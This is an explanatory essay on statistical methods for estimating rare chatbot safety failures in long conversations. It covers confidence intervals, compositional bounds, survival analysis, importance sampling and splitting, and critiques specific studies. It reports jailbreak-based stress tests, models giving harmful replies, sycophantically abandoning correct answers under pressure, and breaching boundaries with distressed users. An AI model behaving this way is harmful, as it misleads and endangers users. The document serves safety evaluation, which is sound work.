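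Each interval is based on only 50 conversations, which is plenty to show that a model is dangerous but far too few to show that it is safe. Even if none of the 50 fails, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%, so this design can't distinguish a model that fails once in 20 conversations from one that fails once in a million. Wang and colleagues write that the intervals stabilize at around 50 conversations, but more conversations would still narrow them. If half the conversations fail, the interval is about 29 percentage points wide with 50 conversations and 9 with 500.

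The study also contains 1,632 95% confidence intervals, one for each combination of 68 requests, four methods and six models. Up to about 80 of them could miss the true value, so a surprising result for a single request may be due to chance.

The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the interval for the failure rate is 2.8% to 20.5% for random queries with jailbreaks and 19.5% to 46.7% for paths with a harmful end. Neither interval estimates the model's failure rate with real users. On one request chosen at random, longer conversations raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude but hardly changed those for gpt-oss-120b.

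Testers can replace the distribution with a more realistic one. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for this. The tester writes a short program that defines a graph and how to sample from it, and the software draws independent prompts and computes the interval. This makes the distribution easier to change, but the tester still has to know what real conversations look like.

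### Building a bound from single turns

Another idea is to test single turns and combine the results into a bound for the whole conversation. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026), Liu, Chong and colleagues proposed several ways to do this when an attacker reads each reply before writing the next message.

The simplest bound uses *p*, the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, over every safe state the conversation could be in and every message the attacker is allowed to send. A conversation of *k* turns stays safe with probability at least *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 95%, this bound is 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50.

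To improve on this, Liu and colleagues group similar conversation states into "modes". They assume that the model is very safe on most turns, which stay within a mode, and less safe on the few that cross between modes. In their example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within modes at 98% safety and three crossings at 70%. The bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%, twice the 12% that *p*ᵏ gives with *p* at 90%.

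But an attacker can make more than three crossings. If he can change the subject at every turn, the bound falls to 0.7²⁰, which is less than 0.1%. The example also contradicts the paper's definition of *p* as the worst case over all turns, because *p* can't be 90% if some crossings are only 70% safe.

A second proposal relies on "safety persistence". Here *β* is the lowest probability that the next turn is safe *and* keeps most of the conversation's distance from unsafe territory. Liu and colleagues show that the conversation stays safe with probability at least *β*ᵏ. This bound is never better than the simple bound *p*ᵏ, because a turn that meets both conditions is always safe, so *β* can't be greater than *p*. The improvement they describe when *β* is greater than *p* therefore can't occur.

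The paper's combined formula has a similar problem. After terms cancel, it equals the bound from modes multiplied by *β* once for each crossing, so it can't be higher than the bound from modes alone. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for modes alone, so the two numbers can't both follow from the stated formulas with the same inputs.

There are also gaps between the theory and the experiment. The proof requires the modes to cover every safe state, but the researchers drew each mode's boundary to include only the nearest 90% of its examples, all from safe conversations. The formal guarantee also covers only attackers who change up to five characters of a reference message, but a real attacker can write a different message.

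Even if the bounds are correct, they are too weak to show that failures are rare. GPT-4o's certified probability of staying safe is 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. Under the stronger of the two attacks, it stayed safe in 78% and 62% of trials, respectively. Liu and colleagues point out that observed safety was always above the bound, but a bound that low would be hard to violate.

Part of the weakness comes from the sample size of 100 per mode. If all 100 samples were safe, the 95% lower bound for one turn would be about 97%, which gives a lower bound of only 55% when multiplied over 20 turns. To show this way that fewer than 1 in 1,000 20-turn conversations fail, the tester would have to show that the failure rate at each turn is below 1 in 20,000. That takes 60,000 replies with no failures, the same number as in 3,000 whole conversations. Testing turns separately therefore doesn't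 reduce the number of replies needed, unless the tester has some other reason to believe that most turns are safe.

### What testing alone cannot show

Engineers faced this problem earlier with flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, a test running one copy would take over a million years on average to produce its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

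Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the frequent ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also conclude that someone with no prior knowledge of a program, after seeing it run for *t* hours without a failure, should expect an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 conversations without a failure, there is about an even chance that the first failure comes within the next 3,000.

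Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that showing how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. In one case the total was 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

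### Ways around the limit

Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected in a 2025 mailing-list discussion that 100 cars is a very small fleet. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether cars are safe enough to allow on the roads in such numbers, and evidence from a large fleet arrives only after that decision. Similarly, a developer who plans to learn a chatbot's failure rate from its first hundred million users will get that evidence only after deciding to release it.

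Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Chatbots are closer to this exception than aircraft are, because simulated users can reply without long breaks and thousands of conversations can run at once. A test of three million conversations is expensive but possible.

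Testers can also count a less serious event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would reduce the requirement to about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still stop many crashes from killing people. Thomas (2016) added, in the same discussion, that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

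A chatbot tester could likewise count replies that mildly encourage a delusion, which are much more common than severe ones. But chatbots have no known, stable equivalent of the seat belt to keep most mild failures from becoming severe. Training might remove the mild failures and leave the severe ones, which would lower the count without reducing the danger.

Testers can also combine test results with what they already know. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier analyses ignored knowledge from before the road tests, and that this knowledge can help substantially if the car's design gives strong grounds to expect safety. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from limited prior beliefs and tries to avoid optimistic assumptions about the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from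 Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method and finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims.

How much a test can raise a tester's confidence depends on which failure rates the tester considered possible beforehand. As a simplified example, suppose a tester starts out 90% confident that a model fails in at most 1 in a million conversations. If the remaining 10% is the possibility that it fails in 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 conversations without a failure raise the tester's confidence to over 99%. If the remaining 10% is the possibility of 1 in 500,000, the same result leaves it at almost exactly 90%. A cautious tester has to allow for the second case, so most of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

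A developer's good record gives little reason for confidence in its next model. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a company that had released ten safe models would have a 1 in 12 chance of failing with the eleventh, even if the new model is similar to the old ones.

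None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who credit them with a universal limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

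They also note that faster computers have made very large simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of checking results can be trusted, rather than whether there are enough tests. For long conversations, the equipment is the simulated users and the method of checking is the judge. If a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulated users never say whatever triggers the failure, no number of failure-free conversations with them will reduce that 5%.

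## Measuring how risk changes as a conversation goes on

A conversation-level failure rate counts a failure at turn 3 the same as one at turn 90. To find out when the danger arises, testers also have to record the turn at which each conversation first fails. Medical researchers collect similar data when they follow patients until a relapse or the end of the study. Their methods, called survival analysis, work for conversations with little change.

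### The survival curve and the hazard

Let *T* be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The survival curve *S*(*t*) is the probability that the conversation gets past turn *t* without a failure. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability that the first failure comes at turn *t*, if none has come before. To get past turn *t*, a conversation has to get past every turn up to it, so

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

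If the hazard is the same at every turn, this reduces to the constant-risk formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The hazard differs from the share of bad replies at a given turn, though the two are easy to confuse. In *TAF-MED*, the study of users who plan to treat themselves, 53.1% of replies at the third and last turn were unsafe, but most of these came in conversations that had already failed. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% produced their first unsafe reply at the second turn. Of the 1,350 conversations still without an unsafe reply, only 224 (17%) produced one at the third turn, so the hazard fell by more than two-thirds.

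Many conversations end without a failure. A tester who stops a safe conversation after ten turns knows only that the first failure would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such a conversation censored. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), for example, counts the first reply with a safety score below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3, as a failure, and treats conversations that are still safe after ten turns as censored.

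### A survival table by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method (1958) uses each censored conversation for as long as it lasted. At every turn, the tester calculates the hazard by dividing the number of first failures by the number of conversations that reached that turn without failing, then multiplies the previous survival figure by one minus the hazard. The table shows this calculation for 100 invented conversations.

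| Turn | Still safe at the start | First failures | Ended safely after this turn | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2/100 = 2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 16 | 4/80 = 5% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 17 | 3/60 = 5% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 4/40 = 10% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2/20 = 10% | 71.6% |

The survival figure after turn 5 means that about 28% of conversations would fail if they all lasted five turns. Only 15 of the 100 failed, because most ended early. Both figures are useful, since 15% is the failure rate in the conversations people had and 28% is the risk to someone who keeps talking through turn 5. Leaving out the 67 conversations that ended safely before turn 5 would overstate the risk, because 15 failures among the remaining 33 conversations is 45%.

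The end of the curve is the least certain part because few conversations get that far. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate this uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 43% for the 28% estimate. More than half of the variance comes from turn 5, where only 20 conversations remained.

### When users leave early

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who leave at a given turn would have faced the same risk as those who stay. This may be far from true of real users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are calm, never experience a failure and leave after 10 turns. The other 100 are in distress, face a hazard of 1% per turn and talk for up to 100 turns. Only distressed users remain after turn 10, but the method applies their hazard to everyone, so it estimates that 60% of conversations would fail by turn 100. If everyone had stayed for 100 turns, 6.3% would have failed.

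The bias can also make the estimate too low, because someone who is unnerved by a chatbot's claims might close the app just before the worst reply.

In the example, the tester could remove the bias by drawing separate curves for calm and distressed users and weighting them by group size, but only if the tester can tell the groups apart. Without any assumption about the people who left, the hand-worked table shows only that between 15% (if none of the 67 conversations they left would have failed) and 82% (if all of them would have) of the conversations would have failed by turn 5.

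Tests with simulated users mostly avoid this problem because the tester decides when each conversation ends, but software can end conversations too. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to play people talking to an AI companion, and left out of its failure rates any dialogue that Gemini's own safety filter cut short, though those dialogues may well have been among the most dangerous.

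### Two hazards that look the same for five turns

Suppose one model has a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000. A second model starts at the same hazard, but its hazard doubles every 20 turns. The table shows the share of each model's conversations that contain a failure by a given turn.

| By turn | Constant hazard | Doubling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050% | 0.054% |
| 20 | 0.20% | 0.28% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 1.3% |
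| 100 | 1.0% | 8.4% |

A five-turn test can't realistically distinguish these models. Even a tester who knew that the starting hazard was exactly 1 in 10,000 would need about three million five-turn conversations to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 100-turn conversations, about 100 would usually be enough, since the first model would fail in about one of them and the second in about eight. Each long conversation costs more to run, but this comparison would take roughly a thousandth as many turns in total.

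Timing can also differ between tests that end with nearly the same failure rate. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models in mental-health conversations of up to 20 turns. Some simulated patients followed a planned escalation, while others adapted to each reply and targeted any weakness. The models overstepped a boundary, for example by promising that the patient would definitely be fine, in 87.3% of the planned conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. But the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average in the planned conversations and turn 4.64 in the adaptive ones.

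Those averages include only conversations with a breach, so they can mislead when used to compare models. If one model failed in 1% of conversations, always at turn 2, and another failed in every conversation at turn 9, the first would have the worse average because its breaches came earlier. A survival curve would show that the first model is much safer.

### A hazard can fall while the failure rate rises

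Liao and colleagues tested ten models in 1,300 scenarios, running each scenario separately at one, three, five and seven turns. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. They also report when the seven-turn conversations first became unsafe, so readers can estimate the hazard at each turn.

| Turns | First failures, as a share of all conversations | Approximate hazard per turn |
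|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Longer conversations were more likely to contain a failure, but the risk at each further turn fell after turn 3. Joining the results of the four separate tests into one curve would be misleading, because 9.8% of one-turn conversations failed, while only 4.6% of seven-turn conversations failed at the first turn. The simulated user may press harder when it has only one message.

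The hazard could have fallen even if no model became safer as its conversations went on. Across the ten models, the share of unsafe conversations ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. Conversations with less safe models tend to fail early, so those that remain come increasingly from safer ones.

Such a mixture can make the combined hazard fall even if each conversation's risk stays constant. Suppose half of conversations have a constant hazard of 10% per turn and the other half 1%. The combined hazard is 5.5% at turn 1, 3.7% at turn 10 and 1.5% at turn 30, because most of the riskier conversations have failed by then.

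The same problem led to a dispute about AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute that a human would need for the task. In February 2026, its author, Toby Ord, concluded instead from a newer analysis that the hazard systematically falls (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). But Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curves behind this conclusion can't support it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves even if the hazard within each task were constant or rising.

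Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the hazard within a task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run, the hazard rises within a task. In data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in an older data release, the evidence was against a constant or falling hazard. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

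This method assumes that runs of the same task are independent, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued. Testers don't need the second assumption for conversations, because they can observe the same conversation at every turn. They can also run each persona many times to check whether the hazard rises or falls within personas, which an overall curve alone can't show.

### Sudden changes of subject and gradual drift

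Li, Krishnan and Padman (October 2025) used survival analysis in *Time-to-Inconsistency* to study what makes models abandon correct answers. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions on 39 academic subjects. Whenever the first answer was correct, they followed it with up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations without one after eight rounds as censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

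The researchers converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used the distance between consecutive messages to measure how abruptly the conversation had shifted, and the sum of these distances to measure its cumulative drift. They then fitted several models to predict when each conversation would fail.

One was the Cox proportional-hazards model:

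*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that can have any shape, *x* is a feature such as the latest shift, and *β* is its effect. Under this model, a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn, so if a sudden shift triples the hazard at turn 2, it must also triple it at turn 7. In statistical tests, the effect of sudden shifts changed over the conversation (*p* = 0.032), as did the differences between language models in their response to drift (*p* = 0.003).

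The Cox models' predictions were poor. Li and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would score about 0.25. The Cox models averaged 0.34 over the eight rounds, while accelerated failure time models, in which features stretch or shrink the time until failure, scored about 0.18. Yet the Cox models ranked conversations by risk almost as well as the accelerated failure time models did. A modest change in one feature's effect seems unlikely to make a model that ranks so well predict worse than a constant guess, so the way the researchers turned its output into probabilities may also have contributed to the poor score.

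One of the accelerated models had a Brier score of 0.000 at round 8, which is implausibly good for a real forecast. These models used summaries of each whole conversation, and those summaries may reveal how long the conversation lasted.

Sudden shifts strongly predicted failure. For GPT-4o, they were associated with a hazard about 4.7 times as high in the Cox model and a time to failure about 15% as long in the accelerated failure time model. Cumulative drift appeared protective, with times to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

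The apparent protective effect has simpler explanations. Cumulative drift is a running total, so a conversation that survives eight rounds has more time to build it up than one that fails at the second. The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, but a conversation that has already survived several large shifts probably involves an easy question or a model that is hard to sway, and would be less likely to fail next time anyway. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift typically failed after 4.2 rounds, while low-risk ones lasted about eight, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

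The finding on sudden shifts is more convincing, but the challenges came from eight fixed templates. A large shift may partly reflect which template came next, and a template that suggests a specific wrong answer could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to its distance from the previous message. Separating these effects would require an experiment that varies the size of the shift while keeping the type of pressure the same.

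Li and colleagues also built a warning system. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and raised a false alert in 19% of those that didn't. This is useful when most conversations fail, as they did in this test. If only 1 in 1,000 failed, the same alert rates would produce about 250 false alerts for every correct one.

### Flat, early and two-peaked hazards

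*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) shows how much the pattern of risk over a conversation can vary between models. The study adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent had to reply either that it was waiting or that it was eating the marshmallow, which ended the run. The study included 84,540 runs with eight models, and varied the agent's assigned age, its liking for marshmallows, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself first.

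About 6% of agents ate the marshmallow at the first step. After that, the hazard averaged around 0.7% per step. Kaplan–Meier curves for the separate models showed three patterns:

- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late.

A five-step test would catch most of the risk in the second group but miss the late peak in the third. The odds of eating at any step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, so part of the early peak may come from child characters giving in immediately.

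The rules allow eating the marshmallow, and an agent told to play a child who craves sweets could be following its instructions well by eating it. The study is therefore better evidence that hazards can change over time in different ways than that any of these models is unreliable. The longest run also had only 20 one-line decisions, so it was very different from a long conversation with a distressed person.

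### Failing at the last turn and failing at any turn

The final-turn failure rate counts only conversations whose last reply is bad, so it can never be higher than the conversation-level, or any-turn, rate. The difference comes from conversations that contain a bad reply but don't end with one. In *TAF-MED*, 71.6% of conversations contained an unsafe reply and 53.1% ended with one. For serious failures, the any-turn rate is usually the right one to use, since a correction may come too late.

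Testers also have to decide whether to continue a test after the first failure. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, stops there by default, since a broken program can cause more failures later and hide the original cause. The results up to the first failure are enough to draw a survival curve, but they can't show whether the model would have recovered. For conversations, it is usually better to continue and record the first failure separately.

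In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for assistants with long-term memory, which store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. They checked whether irrelevant memories leaked into replies and whether memories made a model too ready to agree with the user. They also checked whether models used helpful memories.

Most of the benchmark consists of single questions, but 150 of these also appear at the end of conversations of three to five turns. Half of the comparison used conversations that led naturally to the question, and the other half used conversations about something unrelated.

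For leaks and excessive agreement, final-turn failure rates stayed broadly close to the single-question rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed too readily 98% of the time on single questions, 98% after a natural conversation and 100% after an unrelated one. It leaked at least once in 66% of natural conversations and 70% of unrelated ones, compared with 64% when the researchers asked the single question three times and counted any failure. They conclude that single questions can be a cheap substitute for conversations.

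Helpful memories were an exception. GPT-5.2 failed to use them properly 46% of the time after a natural conversation, up from 26%, so a test that asked only a single question would have missed much of the problem.

The similarity in the other categories may not extend to long conversations. With 50 questions in each category, a rate near 65% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the researchers chose the questions because they cause failures. The study's Kaplan–Meier curves show when failures first appeared, but the difficult question always came last, so a rise in the hazard at the end would partly reflect the design of the test.

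### From frequent failures to rare ones

These studies can estimate how the hazard changes during a conversation because they all count failures that happen often. To estimate the hazard in one stretch of a conversation to within about 50%, a tester needs roughly 16 first failures in that stretch, or about 80 for five stretches. If 1 in 1,000 conversations fails, the tester would need about 80,000 full-length conversations, and more if the failures are spread unevenly across the stretches.

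An easier approach is to use milder failures to estimate how the hazard changes over a conversation. The tester plots the hazard of replies that mildly encourage a delusion, then assumes that the hazard of severe failures follows the same curve at, say, a hundredth of the height. But this is another proportional-hazards assumption, and it could easily be wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs on Claude.ai tended to build up over a conversation, so severe failures may come later than mild ones. The curve would then underestimate the danger of long conversations. With even 20 severe failures, a tester can roughly check the assumption by comparing how late they occur with how late the mild ones do.

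The studies of frequent failures still give test designers good reasons to run long conversations, record the first failure in each one, and analyse different models and kinds of user separately. But their hazard ratios and peak turns shouldn't be applied to serious failures, because a model that gives up a correct answer when someone says "Are you sure?" may still refuse to explain how to make a poison.

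### Beyond the longest conversation tested

A fitted curve can be continued to any length, but the data stop at the longest conversation tested. Suppose a tester has measured the doubling hazard perfectly up to turn 100, when 8.4% of conversations have failed. The share that fail by turn 200 depends on what happens next:

| Hazard after turn 100 | Failed by turn 200 |
|---|---|
| Returns to 1 in 10,000 | 9.3% |
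| Stays at its turn-100 level | 33% |
| Keeps doubling every 20 turns | 95% |

All three possibilities fit the first 100 turns equally well. The only firm conclusion is that at least 8.4% of conversations would fail by turn 200, since the share that have failed can't decrease as the conversations continue. Even this applies only to the kinds of users and conversations in the test.

Measured curves can change direction as a conversation gets longer. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tracked how long models could keep following a user's instructions, over up to 50 turns. MiniMax-M2 at first kept up with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but it dropped sharply after 10 turns and was no better than the second-tier models by turn 15. A curve fitted to the first 10 turns would have ranked it with the leaders. In *MIRAGE*, summarizing the older parts of a conversation also changed the pattern.

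Before extending a risk curve past the tested turns, a tester can fit it to the first 50 turns and check whether it predicts turns 51 to 100. If it doesn't, the tester has no reason to trust it at turn 150. If it does, a short extension is reasonable as long as the user's situation and the software stay much the same. The tester should report an extension to several times the tested length as a scenario and state the assumption behind it.

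The number of conversations that reach the end also limits what the tester can claim. If 300 conversations are still safe after turn 90 and none fails in the next ten turns, the tester has 3,000 turns without a failure and can put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 per turn on the hazard. Even if the hazard stayed within that bound, up to 9.5% of the surviving conversations could fail over another 100 turns.

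## Estimating probabilities too small to observe directly

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in a million by running ordinary conversations takes many millions of conversations. Physicists and engineers have two older methods for estimating such small probabilities with far fewer runs. In importance sampling, they sample from an altered system that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. In splitting, they copy the runs that have come closest to failing and continue the copies. Researchers have recently adapted both methods to language models, usually to estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single reply to a fixed message shows the unwanted behaviour.

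### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five safety-trained open models. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 more times at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

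| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The second column counts a request the same whether 1 or 5,000 of its replies are harmful, so it is not a failure rate. It also depends heavily on the judge. Even if the model never failed, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 50,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply to about 18% of requests, which is roughly the figure for Olmo-3-7B. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, it would be 63% of requests. Judge error is a less plausible explanation for the Llama models' high figures, but it could substantially change the exact figure for a fairly safe model.

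### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and it still can't measure a probability of 1 in a million. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from a different model. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the tested model writes reply *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model writes it, and *h*(*x*) equal 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

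Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *h*(*x*)

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the altered model, in which each harmful reply has a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The tester samples replies from the altered model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by the number of samples. The result is exactly right on average, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can.

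Suppose only one possible reply is harmful, and the tested model writes it 1 time in 10,000 while the altered model writes it half the time. Its weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 samples, the altered model writes it about 500 times, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 3% of the true value. Direct sampling would need 10 million replies to be as precise.

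Real models can fail in very many ways, so the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting a model's activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. To keep each altered model close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities and let the original model finish a reply that the altered one had begun. They used an automatic search over a tenth of the requests to set the strength of each adjustment.

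With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which they tested with 20 leading questions each. It helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The method requires the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on Claude or GPT. The researchers also compared its estimates with direct sampling only for probabilities that direct sampling could measure, leaving out requests for which sampling found no harmful replies. Even a request with 10 harmful replies in 10,000 has a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. Some of the method's estimates are far smaller than anything the researchers could check, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a request for ways to make someone feel inferior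 because of their gender.

A precise estimate for one wording may also be a poor guide to the next. When the researchers had another model reword that request 25 times, without trying to trick Phi-4, the estimated probability for the worst version was 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies more often. A tester therefore needs estimates for many messages and a way to extrapolate from them to untested ones.

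### When the altered model misses a kind of failure

An importance-sampling estimate can look stable and still be badly wrong. Suppose the tested model fails in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reply. The altered model produces A in half its replies but B in only one in a million. Each A failure then has a weight of 0.0001, and each B failure has a weight of 50.

In 999 of 1,000 tests with 1,000 samples each, B never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining test, B appears once and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but a tester who ran the test five times would probably get five similar estimates and conclude that the method had worked.

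Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. With *N* samples, the squared relative error is

[(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*] / *N*

where *r* is the altered model's failure rate and *D* measures how much the weights of its failures vary. Making the altered model fail more often reduces the first term. But if it does so by repeating one easy kind of failure, *D* can grow enormously. In the example with A and B, *D* is about 125,000, which makes the variance 25 times as large as that of direct sampling.

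Yang and colleagues propose retraining a copy of the tested model towards the failure while penalizing it for straying from the original. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important files, the signal could be how likely the model is to issue a delete command. This signal would also reward harmless deletions, which waste samples. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than using a signal that misses some real failures, because no later step can recover them.

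They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The easiest events to verify were whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For those events, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million. That figure accounts for training.

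The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. Estimates for an event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million could therefore range from 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure with negligible risk from one that would occur daily at deployment scale, but too rough to show that an update has halved the risk.

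### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, without changing the tested model. It estimates the probability that a run completes each stage, given that it completed the one before, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of failure.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in a million and the path to it has six stages, with a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. The tester starts 1,000 runs and keeps the roughly 100 that pass the first stage. Copying each of these ten times gives 1,000 runs again, which the tester continues to the second stage, and so on. If the runs within each stage are independent and equally likely to pass it, each stage adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the squared relative error. The total over six stages is 0.054, giving a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million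 runs for the same precision, compared with 1,000 runs at each of the six stages, or 6,000 in total, here.

Copies of the same run share a history, however, so their outcomes are correlated. Runs at the same stage can also have very different chances of ending in failure. Both effects make the real error larger than the ideal one, sometimes much larger.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of splitting from molecular simulation to replies that a model is still writing. The software starts a fixed number of replies with equal weights that add up to 1. It pauses at set points and sorts the unfinished replies into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some replies and drops others so that each bin has about the same number, while keeping each bin's total weight the same.

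For example, suppose 95 of 100 unfinished replies look harmless and 5 look worrying, each with a weight of 0.01. After the software resamples them, there are 50 of each. The harmless ones now weigh 0.019 each and the worrying ones 0.001. If one of the worrying replies turns out to be a failure, it adds 0.001 to the estimated probability instead of 0.01, so the test can measure much smaller probabilities. The estimate is correct on average however the software sorts the replies, though bad sorting makes it less precise.

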